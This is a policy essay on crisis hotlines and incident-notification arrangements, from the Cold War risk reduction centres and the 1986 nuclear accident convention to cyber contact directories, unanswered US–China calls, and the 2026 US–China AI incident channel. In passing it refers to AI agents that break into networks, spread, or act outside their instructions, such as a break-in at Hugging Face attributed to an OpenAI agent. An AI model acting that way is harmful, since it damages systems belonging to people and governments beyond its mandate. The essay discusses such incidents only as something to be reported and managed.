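The exchange of notices continued into the war in Ukraine. In 2022 the American centre sent 1,182 notices under New START and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but the United States kept sending notices unilaterally until June. Both governments also promised to keep notifying each other of missile launches. New START expired in February 2026, which removed the main source of traffic between the two centres.

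Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an escalation, even though Gottemoeller was the chief US negotiator of New START and might be expected to favour the centres. The message counts show that the channel is reliable, but not that it has prevented anyone from misreading events.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

A warning sent on time can still fail to reach the people who need it. Before launching a large research rocket in January 1995, Norwegian scientists notified the Russian foreign ministry through the established procedure. For reasons that remain unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry, so the crews of Russia's early-warning radars did not expect the launch. When they detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. He and his top military leaders then spent several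 minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used for ordering a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov rank this among the closest nuclear calls so far.

Norway had fully followed the procedure, so the failure was in Russia's internal routing. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach was similarly delayed inside the Australian government.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have arrived if the procedure had involved Russia's risk reduction centre. That is plausible, since the centre and the radar crews belonged to the same ministry. But the notice would still have had to get from the centre to the crews, and nobody can be sure it would have done so without knowing why the original was lost. Testing the line between two capitals every two hours does not check this last step. A better test would begin with a notice from abroad and end with a reply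 from the person who would otherwise raise the alarm.

### The 1986 nuclear accident convention

The agreements described so far mostly concern armed forces. The closest precedent for accidents in civilian industry is the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). States adopted it five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union did not admit until a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

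The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state. It covers private facilities as well as government ones, so a state must report such an accident even if it does not own the facility. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

A state must notify "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. This first notice contains only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly supply whatever it has of the following:

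- the time, location and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the general characteristics of the release, including its quantity and composition
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- how the release is likely to behave over time

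The sender provides updates at suitable intervals until the emergency is over and must answer an affected state's questions promptly, as far as reasonably practicable. Recipients may use the data freely unless the sender supplied it in confidence. Each state must also name a point of contact that is always available, and the IAEA keeps the list.

The first notice serves as a holding message until the full report follows. The drafters handled uncertainty well by requiring a state to send only the data it has at the time and allowing it to give an assumed cause. An official therefore need not know why a reactor overheated before sending the notice.

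The weak point is that the state with the accident decides whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. The French radiation safety institute, IRSN, concluded that it had most likely come from somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, but no government reported an accident. The levels over Europe were harmless, so a government could have argued that it had no duty to report the release. Monitoring stations at least made it possible to detect the release and estimate its origin, whereas the victims of an AI agent may find nothing in their logs that points to a country.

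### Cyber incidents: the OSCE and the US–Russian link

Governments began to extend these arrangements to computer networks in 2013. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, adopted a first set of cyber confidence-building measures that year and added more in 2016. Members agree to name points of contact, share information about threats, and consult each other when an incident might cause a misunderstanding. The measures are voluntary and set no deadline for reporting an incident.

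Seven years passed before anyone used the OSCE's notification system to report an incident. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the first case was the SolarWinds hack in late 2020, in which intruders entered US government networks through updates to a widely used program. The United States later attributed the hack to Russian intelligence, so the system's first use concerned deliberate espionage rather than an accident.

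Washington and Moscow also set up a cyber link in 2013 with three parts: exchanges of technical data between the two countries' computer emergency teams, written notices and questions through the risk reduction centres, and a secure telephone line between senior officials at the White House and the Russian Security Council. David Ignatius of The Washington Post reported in November 2016 that the Obama administration had used the link on 31 October to warn Moscow about interference in the US presidential election. That message, too, dealt with a deliberate act rather than a misunderstanding of the kind the link was meant to clear up.

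The American centre reports that from 2017 to 2022 it handled 26 cyber messages, under the OSCE measures and the US–Russian link combined, and almost 12,900 messages under New START. One reason for the difference is that New START's notices were compulsory, while the cyber messages are mostly voluntary. Another is that a treaty can specify exactly which missile movements require a notice, while officials have to judge whether a network intrusion is worth reporting. An AI channel that relied on voluntary reports of loosely defined incidents would probably carry about as few messages as the cyber channels.

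### The UN's directory and its missing template

The largest cyber arrangement is the UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, a list of officials that states have named to handle cyber incidents. It developed slowly, as Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026) describes. UN expert groups raised the idea of national contacts in 2013 and proposed a directory in 2015, and states agreed to set one up in 2022. The UN's disarmament office launched it on 9 May 2024, when 92 states had named a contact. More than 120 had done so by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

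The directory helps a government find the right person to ask about an incident, which is useful to states with no other channel to each other. It does not require anyone to report anything. Some states proposed adding features such as real-time information sharing and a way to settle disputes, but others raised concerns. Several also objected to using the directory to make political judgements about other states' conduct.

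The UN tests the directory with a "ping", an email that each contact should acknowledge within 24 hours. It sent the first ping in June 2024 and ran the first simulation exercise in March 2025. The directory's mandate now includes regular tests of both kinds. The 24-hour limit is lax compared with the checks between Washington and Moscow every two hours, and it would be too slow for an incident in which an AI agent is still spreading.

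The directory still has no agreed message template. In July 2024 states asked the UN secretariat to develop one for voluntary use, and the disarmament office circulated an example in March 2025. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* reports that Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Slovakia had by then proposed elements such as contact information, roles and responsibilities, and preferred communication channels. A recipient can learn from these details who is writing and how to reply, but a frightened government mainly needs to know what has happened, which the list in the nuclear accident convention covers.

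States left out or postponed the secretariat's template when the negotiations ended in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. Dominioni lists a voluntary standard template as an open question for the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum that took over in 2026. Mandatory templates never won broad support, because states saw them as an intrusion on their right to decide what to share and how.

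The Global Mechanism discussed the directory at its first substantive meeting in July 2026. Russia pressed for improvements to it, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The European Union supports the directory but wants it to complement existing national, regional and bilateral channels, as CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* explains. So states that disagree about much else want the directory, but they have not agreed on what its users should write to each other. Two governments could agree on a template more easily than 193 can, and the formats used by the risk reduction centres began as bilateral agreements.

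### What carries over to AI

The fixed fields in earlier agreements carry over well to AI incidents. Officials can decide years ahead that a first message will contain a time, a place and an assumed cause, even if they can't imagine the incident. Deciding this early removes most of the drafting and arguing between ministries from the first hour.

AI incidents also call for staffed desks like those in earlier agreements. Each desk needs an officer on duty with instructions on whom to wake; an inbox that staff check once a day, like the one that received OpenAI's email, is not enough. The desk also needs a rehearsed way to reach the people who might act on a false alarm, which for AI would include network defenders as well as military commanders.

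Routine traffic is harder to reproduce. It keeps staff in practice and makes silence noticeable, which would be valuable with China, whose officials, as Ruhl points out, have ignored crisis lines in the past. But the centres had routine traffic because arms control treaties required a notice whenever certain weapons moved, and no treaty requires anything similar for AI. Ruhl suggests notices of major training runs and new military AI systems. Governments may be reluctant to reveal those, so scheduled test messages and reports of minor incidents are easier to start with.

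The triggers for notification transfer least well to AI incidents. A missile launch is a single, countable event, and the government that must give notice owns the missile and has chosen the date. The other side can usually detect the launch by satellite and radar, so it will soon discover a false or missing notice. An AI incident has no scheduled date, and two governments may disagree about whether one has happened. At the UN, some states proposed a common glossary of cyber terms. Others objected that it would be slow and unlikely to succeed, and the result was an invitation for states to share their national views on what the terms mean. Agreeing on what counts as an AI system acting "outside its instructions" will probably be no easier.

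AI incidents also tend to begin in companies. Among these agreements, only the nuclear accident convention makes a state responsible for reporting accidents at private firms, much as the International Health Regulations make it responsible for reporting outbreaks that its doctors discover. But a reactor is licensed and stays in one place, and its operator already reports to a national regulator. AI developers often have no such duty. The UN talks did not solve this problem either. Some states proposed private-sector points of contact, but China and the United States were among those that reacted cautiously.

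## Why do crisis lines go unused or unanswered?

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Chinese officials answer test calls and holiday greetings, but in most crises since 1999 they have delayed talking or refused. The two governments' AI channel of September 2026 will depend on the same system in Beijing, so the reasons the earlier lines failed matter for the new one too.

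### The agreements

In January 1998 the two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In April they announced the leaders' line (Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026). President Bill Clinton used it that year to ask President Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, according to RSIS (2023), a Singapore research school.

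The Defense Telephone Link followed in 2008, after years of American requests. It is mainly a procedure for arranging calls. General Mark Milley, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2019, had to send each request for a call through the American embassy in Beijing to an office of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He had no other way to reach his counterpart, and arranging a call took "days if not weeks", according to Milley in *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*.

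The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex that both militaries accepted, lets either side request a call without notice in a crisis. Karson and Koh consider the Link too slow for AI incidents because it requires 48 hours' notice, but that requirement applies only to routine calls. The receiving side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and if the requested official is unavailable, another may take the call. The rules therefore allow a call within the hour, but the mechanism is voluntary, and the receiving side may take up to a day to reply and may decline.

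### From Belgrade to the balloon

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Bill Clinton wanted to tell President Jiang Zemin that it was a mistake, and to ask for help with the crowds that had trapped the US ambassador in the embassy in Beijing. Jiang would not talk to him. Jiang did take a call from the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, over the Moscow–Beijing hotline, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) reports. He spoke to Clinton on 14 May, after Clinton had sent a letter, received the Chinese ambassador and written his condolences in a guest book, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000).

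On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane about 100 kilometres off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed at a Chinese base with its crew of 24. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent the day trying to reach China's foreign ministry. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), he recalls that the ministry called him some 12 hours after the collision and presented five accusations and demands. The negotiators lost two days arguing over who was at fault. Prueher then suggested to Washington that they "just call it a collision", and the crew went home after 11 days.

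In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Afterwards, neither Milley nor the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China also suspended the maritime talks, and military communication at sea began to recover only after the two presidents met in November 2023, according to *Strengthening Sino-US Maritime Crisis Management* (Wang, 2024).

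On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Days later, Wei's ministry said it had refused because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

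### The calls that went through

In autumn 2020 some officials in Beijing feared that the Trump administration would start a military crisis to help win the November election. By mid-October the PLA was accusing the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. The defence secretary, Mark Esper, had his staff send a reassurance through a back channel and postponed a military exercise in Asia until after the vote, according to Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*. On 22 October he told Milley to contact General Li Zuocheng, the PLA's chief of joint staff, and the two generals spoke over the Link on 30 October.

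The call had taken eight days to arrange, even though Beijing had strong reason to listen, and by then it mostly confirmed what the Chinese already knew. The day before the call, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman had told reporters that the US side had "no intention of creating a military crisis", according to Zhang (2020), *US says it's not mulling drone strikes*, in the state-run China Daily.

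Milley and Li spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Milley's timeline shows that the PLA had asked for this call on 31 December, and that his own staff had been seeking another call since November. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) notes that the call was at China's request, which without these dates makes it sound like a response to the riot. The timeline ends with reports on 30 January that the PLA was lowering its readiness. Trump's departure from office ten days earlier could explain this at least as well as the call does.

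### Waiting for permission

One explanation is that Chinese officials must wait for their superiors to decide what to say. PLA leaders can talk to foreign militaries in a crisis only after civilian party leaders have approved their talking points, according to Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer*. Junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government also risk being accused of foreign influence, according to Freeman and McFarland. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Mishra (2024, *China*) that a telecommunications office in the leadership compound reportedly receives messages on the defence hotlines first and then decides which military body should get them.

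David Sedney, who negotiated the Link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that when the subject was sensitive, the staff who answered would promise to call back once their leadership was ready, and "nothing would happen". Refusing a call is also safe for the operator, as a 1969 case shows. During border fighting between China and the Soviet Union, the Soviet premier phoned Beijing and asked for Mao Zedong. The operator, who had no instructions to do so, called him a revisionist and refused to connect him.

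The Hainan collision fits this explanation best. The foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, was changing planes in France when he heard of it. Tang (2009) writes in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* that when he got home two days later, his staff told him the "Center", meaning the party leadership, had already set the overall approach and the tactics. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, learned at a seminar in Beijing some years later that five reports had gone up from Hainan and that they all differed. The navy, the army commander, the senior party official and the governor had each sent one. Chinese participants confirmed to Blair that they simply had not worked out what to do.

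The need for approval explains delay, but not every unanswered or refused call. Pelosi's trip was in the news before she landed, so Beijing had time to prepare talking points. In 2023 China refused clearly and gave a reason. Beijing can also delegate when it wants to. According to China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, battalion and brigade commanders on the disputed border with India have at least six hotlines that they can use immediately.

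### Silence as a message

Some Chinese scholars say the silence is deliberate. Wang, a specialist on the South China Sea, writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure" (translated by China Brief). She sees this as a way to prevent accidental escalation, while American officials see it as a cause.

Belgrade is the best evidence for her view. Jiang was able to take foreign calls while Clinton was waiting, since he took Yeltsin's on the Monday after the bombing, though Yeltsin also opposed the bombing and so was easier to talk to without a prepared position. The refusals of 2022 and 2023 also fit her view, as does Beijing's treatment of its neighbours. It set up a naval hotline with Vietnam while relations were good, but left calls from the Philippines unanswered in 2023, when relations with Manila were bad.

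China Brief infers that Beijing's leaders see no immediate danger of escalation when they do not answer, and are worried when they do. The 2020 calls support this, since Beijing feared an attack and talked. But Washington would be unwise to rely on it. Wang counts the 12-hour silence in 2001 as deliberate pressure, while the Chinese officials whom Blair met remembered confusion. Deliberate pressure and confusion look the same from outside, and a government that mistook confusion for calm could make a serious error.

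### "Seatbelts for speeders"

Freeman and McFarland give most prominence to a third explanation. They compare a hotline to a seatbelt for a speeding driver, which makes speeding safer and so encourages it. On this view, a hotline lets the United States send ships and aircraft close to China, knowing that a phone call can smooth over any accident. Defense Priorities' *Managing the Complex Maritime Disputes That Divide China and the US* (2023) had already used the seatbelt comparison to describe Beijing's view of crisis management in general.

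Chinese officials have complained for decades that the underlying problem is foreign military activity near China. Tang writes that American surveillance flights had become more frequent and come closer in the months before the collision, despite repeated protests, and he told Prueher that it was an error to treat the incident as a technical matter. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said that the best way to prevent close encounters was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace (Michigan Public, 2023). Wang argues more precisely that the existing rules of conduct suit chance meetings but hardly apply when China sends ships to drive off an American warship, because both crews mean to be there.

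The argument fits the Hainan incident and Pelosi's visit. It also fits an episode in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship, the Pentagon's calls went unanswered, and the two sides did not talk until about 24 hours later. It fits the embassy bombing and the balloon incident less well, because a hotline would not tempt the United States to bomb another embassy, and the balloon was Chinese.

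There is also little sign that withholding communication makes the other side more cautious. A Chinese research group that Wang cites counted about 1,000 sorties by large American reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2023, when military contacts were largely frozen until November. Beijing did not get the restraint it wanted by staying silent, though there might have been even more sorties with a working line.

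China has kept signing agreements, which suggests that its leaders don't fully accept the seatbelt argument. Freeman and McFarland reply that Beijing values the negotiations themselves as a way to repair relations after a crisis. Chinese experts also disagree. Hu Bo, who directs a maritime strategy centre at Peking University, thinks the US–Soviet precedents do not fit because the military competition between China and the United States is unlike any before it (Hu (2022), in *Systemic obstacles and possible solutions to crisis management*). He still supports a direct line between regional commanders, and two such commanders held a call in September 2024. Zhang Tuosheng, in an article that CSIS has translated, calls better crisis management the "primary and strategic task" in security relations with both the United States and Japan.

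Each of the three explanations is probably true of some cases. The need for approval explains silence in the first hours after a surprise, and signalling explains refusals that last days or months. The seatbelt argument explains why Beijing feels so little need to fix either problem. A Chinese official might also apply that argument to AI, complaining that a crisis channel lets American companies release risky agents and apologise afterwards.

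### India's stray missile

China's political system cannot be the full explanation, because a crisis line between India and Pakistan, two other nuclear powers, also went unused. On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The two armies' operations chiefs have a hotline that their staffs use routinely, but India sent no warning over it. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March. India acknowledged it on 11 March and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance.

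The agreements between India and Pakistan did not clearly cover this accident. A 2005 agreement requires notice of ballistic missile tests, but this was a cruise missile and not a test. A 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, but the missile was conventional. India therefore had a line but no clear duty to use it. Its government has never fully explained the two days of silence. It may have wanted to know what had happened before admitting anything, much as Beijing did in 2001. The explanation it gave after waiting was still wrong. An inquiry found that three air force officers had caused the launch by departing from procedure, and India dismissed them in August.

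Pakistan had good reasons to hold back. There was one missile, it did little damage, and nothing else suggested an attack. A ceasefire in Kashmir had held for a year. Pakistan's air force had tracked the missile from its launch and seen it turn towards Pakistan in mid-flight. Bloomberg News reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but did not, because its first assessment suggested that something was amiss. If that is right, Pakistan's restraint depended on radar and lucky timing, and communication played no part. Pakistan would not have taken the same flight for an accident in May 2025, when the two countries were firing missiles at each other.

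### Designing a line that someone will answer

Karson and Koh recommend using crisis lines regularly between emergencies. This keeps staff in practice, but it does not make either side decide to talk. The Defense Telephone Link had passed its test calls and the Indian and Pakistani armies were in regular contact, yet these channels still went unused or unanswered in emergencies.

A civilian host, which they prefer, probably lowers the risk a little, since Beijing tends to cut military contacts first. However, the offices that stayed silent in 1999 and 2001 were also civilian (a president's and a foreign ministry's), and China suspended climate talks as well after Pelosi's visit.

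The case for a narrow scope is stronger. Zhao told Mishra that the US military can warn its Chinese counterparts of imminent satellite collisions without going through the foreign ministry or the embassies. A collision would harm both countries, and the US military can send the warning without blaming anyone or asking for a concession. Many AI incidents would be similar if the messages about them kept to technical facts, except those that began with a government's own operation.

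Authority to answer without fresh approval matters most, and it is easier to grant for a written channel. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's idea of a text line that lets a junior official acknowledge a message without replying to its substance. That might have worked in 2001, when Beijing had five different accounts of events and had not settled on a position. It would have helped less in 2023, when the minister had decided not to talk. An acknowledgement may also lead to nothing further. In 2016, a Chinese ship that seized an American underwater drone confirmed that it had received the US Navy's radio messages and then ignored them.

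Even so, officials can read a written message and act on it while refusing to answer, whereas a telephone call fails completely if nobody picks up. The debate over unanswered calls tends to miss this advantage. A notification may not need a reply. If an American agency reports that a company's AI agent has entered a Chinese network and gives the addresses it is using, Chinese engineers can block those addresses even if their foreign ministry thinks relations are too poor to respond.

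A RAND analyst and a US Army colonel, writing for Pacific Forum, would rather not build another line. They fear it would give false hope, and want Washington to rehearse how its own agencies would coordinate in a crisis with Beijing. Freeman and McFarland suggest keeping several routes open, including quiet official talks and meetings of retired officers, which helped convey Chinese fears to the Pentagon in 2020. Prueher had done something similar on his own. Before the collision he had met two men close to Jiang for tea, one of them the president of the Bank of China, and he went through them when he thought the foreign ministry was not passing on his words correctly.

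### What the record leaves out

Governments keep most crisis messages secret, and the ones that become public are not a fair sample. The Pentagon has much more reason to announce that China refused a call than to announce that a call went well, because publicity about a successful call could embarrass the people who took it. The 2020 calls became widely known only because a book described them and Republican senators accused Milley of disloyalty. Other successful calls may have stayed secret, so the true failure rate is probably lower than the public cases suggest, though nobody outside the two governments can say by how much.

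There are also few cases. Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* counts nine major political-military crises between the United States and China since 1949, and some of those happened before any line existed. With so few cases, three explanations can each account for some of them without any being clearly disproved.

No one can rerun a crisis with the line removed or the call answered, so the effect of a line is hard to isolate. The disputes of 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023 all ended without fighting, although China kept silent at the start. A sceptic could take this as proof that the lines are unnecessary. The crisis of 2020 ended peacefully with a call, but Esper had also sent a private message and postponed an exercise, and the United States was not planning an attack.

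## What have governments agreed on AI incidents, and what do the proposals add?

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government's official summary describes the channel in one sentence, without specifying which incidents call for a message, who will send it or whether the other side has to answer. Several researchers have proposed fuller arrangements, and other governments have made looser promises.

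### Geneva and the lapse that followed

Official talks on AI risk go back to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and affirmed that experts from both governments should discuss advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules.

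The two sides may have wanted different things from the meeting. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The foreign ministry led the Chinese one, with support from agencies for science, planning, industry and the internet. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised forum for managing risk. If so, Beijing had less reason than Washington to press for technical results.

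In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) ranks this agreement as the most significant advance in an otherwise modest record.

China announced a second round of expert talks in its account of an August 2024 meeting between Wang Yi, its top diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser (translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). Biden left office five months after the meeting, and the second round never took place. In September 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official AI talks (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite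 Mutual Distrust*).

President Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to a notice on gov.cn. They did not set up an emergency line, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote after the summit that none existed.

Some Chinese experts wanted one. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Tsinghua scholar warned that other countries could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. RAND's American players had the same worry. She thought a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow topics, including communication about incidents, agreed terminology, and scenario exercises that the two countries would run jointly or in parallel. Parallel exercises would help fill the gap in RAND's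 study, in which nobody played the Chinese side.

### A channel negotiated in trade talks

In early September, two sources told Reuters that the dialogue would begin in the middle of the month under the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. These would be the first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term (Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The two governments ended up holding them as part of a round of trade negotiations in New York, where Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads on trade, discussed AI on Sunday 20 September. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the conversation took place within the "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

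Bessent pressed for an emergency line and described it to CNBC after the meeting. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he wanted to start work on protocols to give both sides a shared understanding of the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors in cyberspace. He also said that OpenAI's management was to blame for the break-in at Hugging Face, and that AI laboratories must answer for what their agents do. That position is reasonable at home, but a foreign government may not accept it. If an American company's agent damaged a Chinese network, Beijing would probably expect an explanation from Washington as well as from the company.

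Finance ministries do not usually negotiate crisis lines, but the choice has advantages. Bessent and He meet often, have their presidents' confidence, and have strong reasons to stay in contact. Their offices are civilian, as Karson and Koh recommended. But neither office monitors networks or tests AI models, so each would have to get its facts from others during an emergency. The choice also makes the AI talks easier to cancel in a quarrel over tariffs, and the future of the two countries' tariff truce was still unsettled after the Shenzhen meeting in November.

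Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each side needs an agency that can evaluate models, define thresholds, balance economic against security interests and authorise the next step. Without such agencies, it argues, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". The difficulty is visible on the American side, where the lead has moved from the National Security Council and State Department to the Treasury in little more than two years.

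### The American and Chinese texts

The White House published the result shortly before midnight on Friday 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Earlier that day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. China published its list of outcomes on Saturday.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet next to the readout from China's State Council. The texts match closely but not completely:

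| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but that the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is probably harmless between negotiators who know what was meant. A duty officer, however, might take the term in its normal research sense of AI that far exceeds human abilities, which would exclude every incident so far. The two governments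 could avoid the problem by defining the technology in the channel's procedures and letting each side keep its own name for it.

Both texts record an agreement to create the channel, but neither says that it is open. Negotiators left the details for later. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account of China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November.

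Several basic points therefore remain unpublished. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments have also not said whether the channel will carry voice or text, or whether the receiver must acknowledge a message. The last omission may be the most serious, because Chinese officials have often left earlier lines unanswered.

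Yuyuan Tantian lists similar open questions: which incidents the two sides must report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Surprisingly, it wants binding constraints on each point, which goes further than Karson and Koh's voluntary channel. A social media post is not a negotiating position, and Beijing might want binding rules mainly because American companies have caused most of the known incidents. Still, American negotiators could reasonably test the idea by proposing a binding duty to acknowledge messages.

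At the same summit, the two countries also promised that their militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. There may soon be two new arrangements, one civilian and one military, and nobody has said publicly which would handle a stray AI-guided drone. Since the first reports of an incident may not reveal whether a military system was involved, the staff handling each arrangement would need instructions to pass messages to the other.

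### Shenzhen and the November exchange

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent described his hopes for the AI talks to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he spoke of the two sides sharing testing methods in future and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, which was not yet in place. Newsroom America's fuller summary, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), says that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models".

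This phrase suggests that the government of the country where a model was made would send the alert. That is convenient when the developer also runs the model, but it works badly for a freely downloadable model, because the developer cannot see its use.

The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November do not mention the channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It also reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. That plan might eventually include the channel. The meeting was warm, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

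Bessent announced a different result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as requiring only that no "major military operation" begin without human involvement. A single drone that opens fire by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI but not military decisions specifically. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

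If the understanding holds, it could make some notifications harder to send. A government whose weapon had fired without an order would want to tell its rival that no human had decided to attack, but in doing so it would also admit that it had failed to keep a human involved. The two countries could agree that a prompt report of a malfunction will not count as a breach.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentions a session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or discussed AI on the margins of the summit, as they did at the September trade talks. But the second round promised in 2024 is a reason not to assume that a scheduled meeting happened. Trump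 and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and that gives both governments a natural deadline for publishing more.

### What the proposals would add

The September texts provide for a communication line but do not require its use. The United States and the Soviet Union were in roughly the same position between 1963 and 1971. Two years before the September agreement, Ruhl proposed an AI version of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. His proposal would add a duty to notify.

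The main difficulty would be setting the threshold for when a government must send a message. If an AI agreement set it as high as the 1971 agreement did, at a risk of nuclear war, it would not have required a message about the Medicare portal or Hugging Face incidents, and officials might wait years before sending their first. A lower threshold would give officials more practice but also lead to more arguments about whether one side had hidden something.

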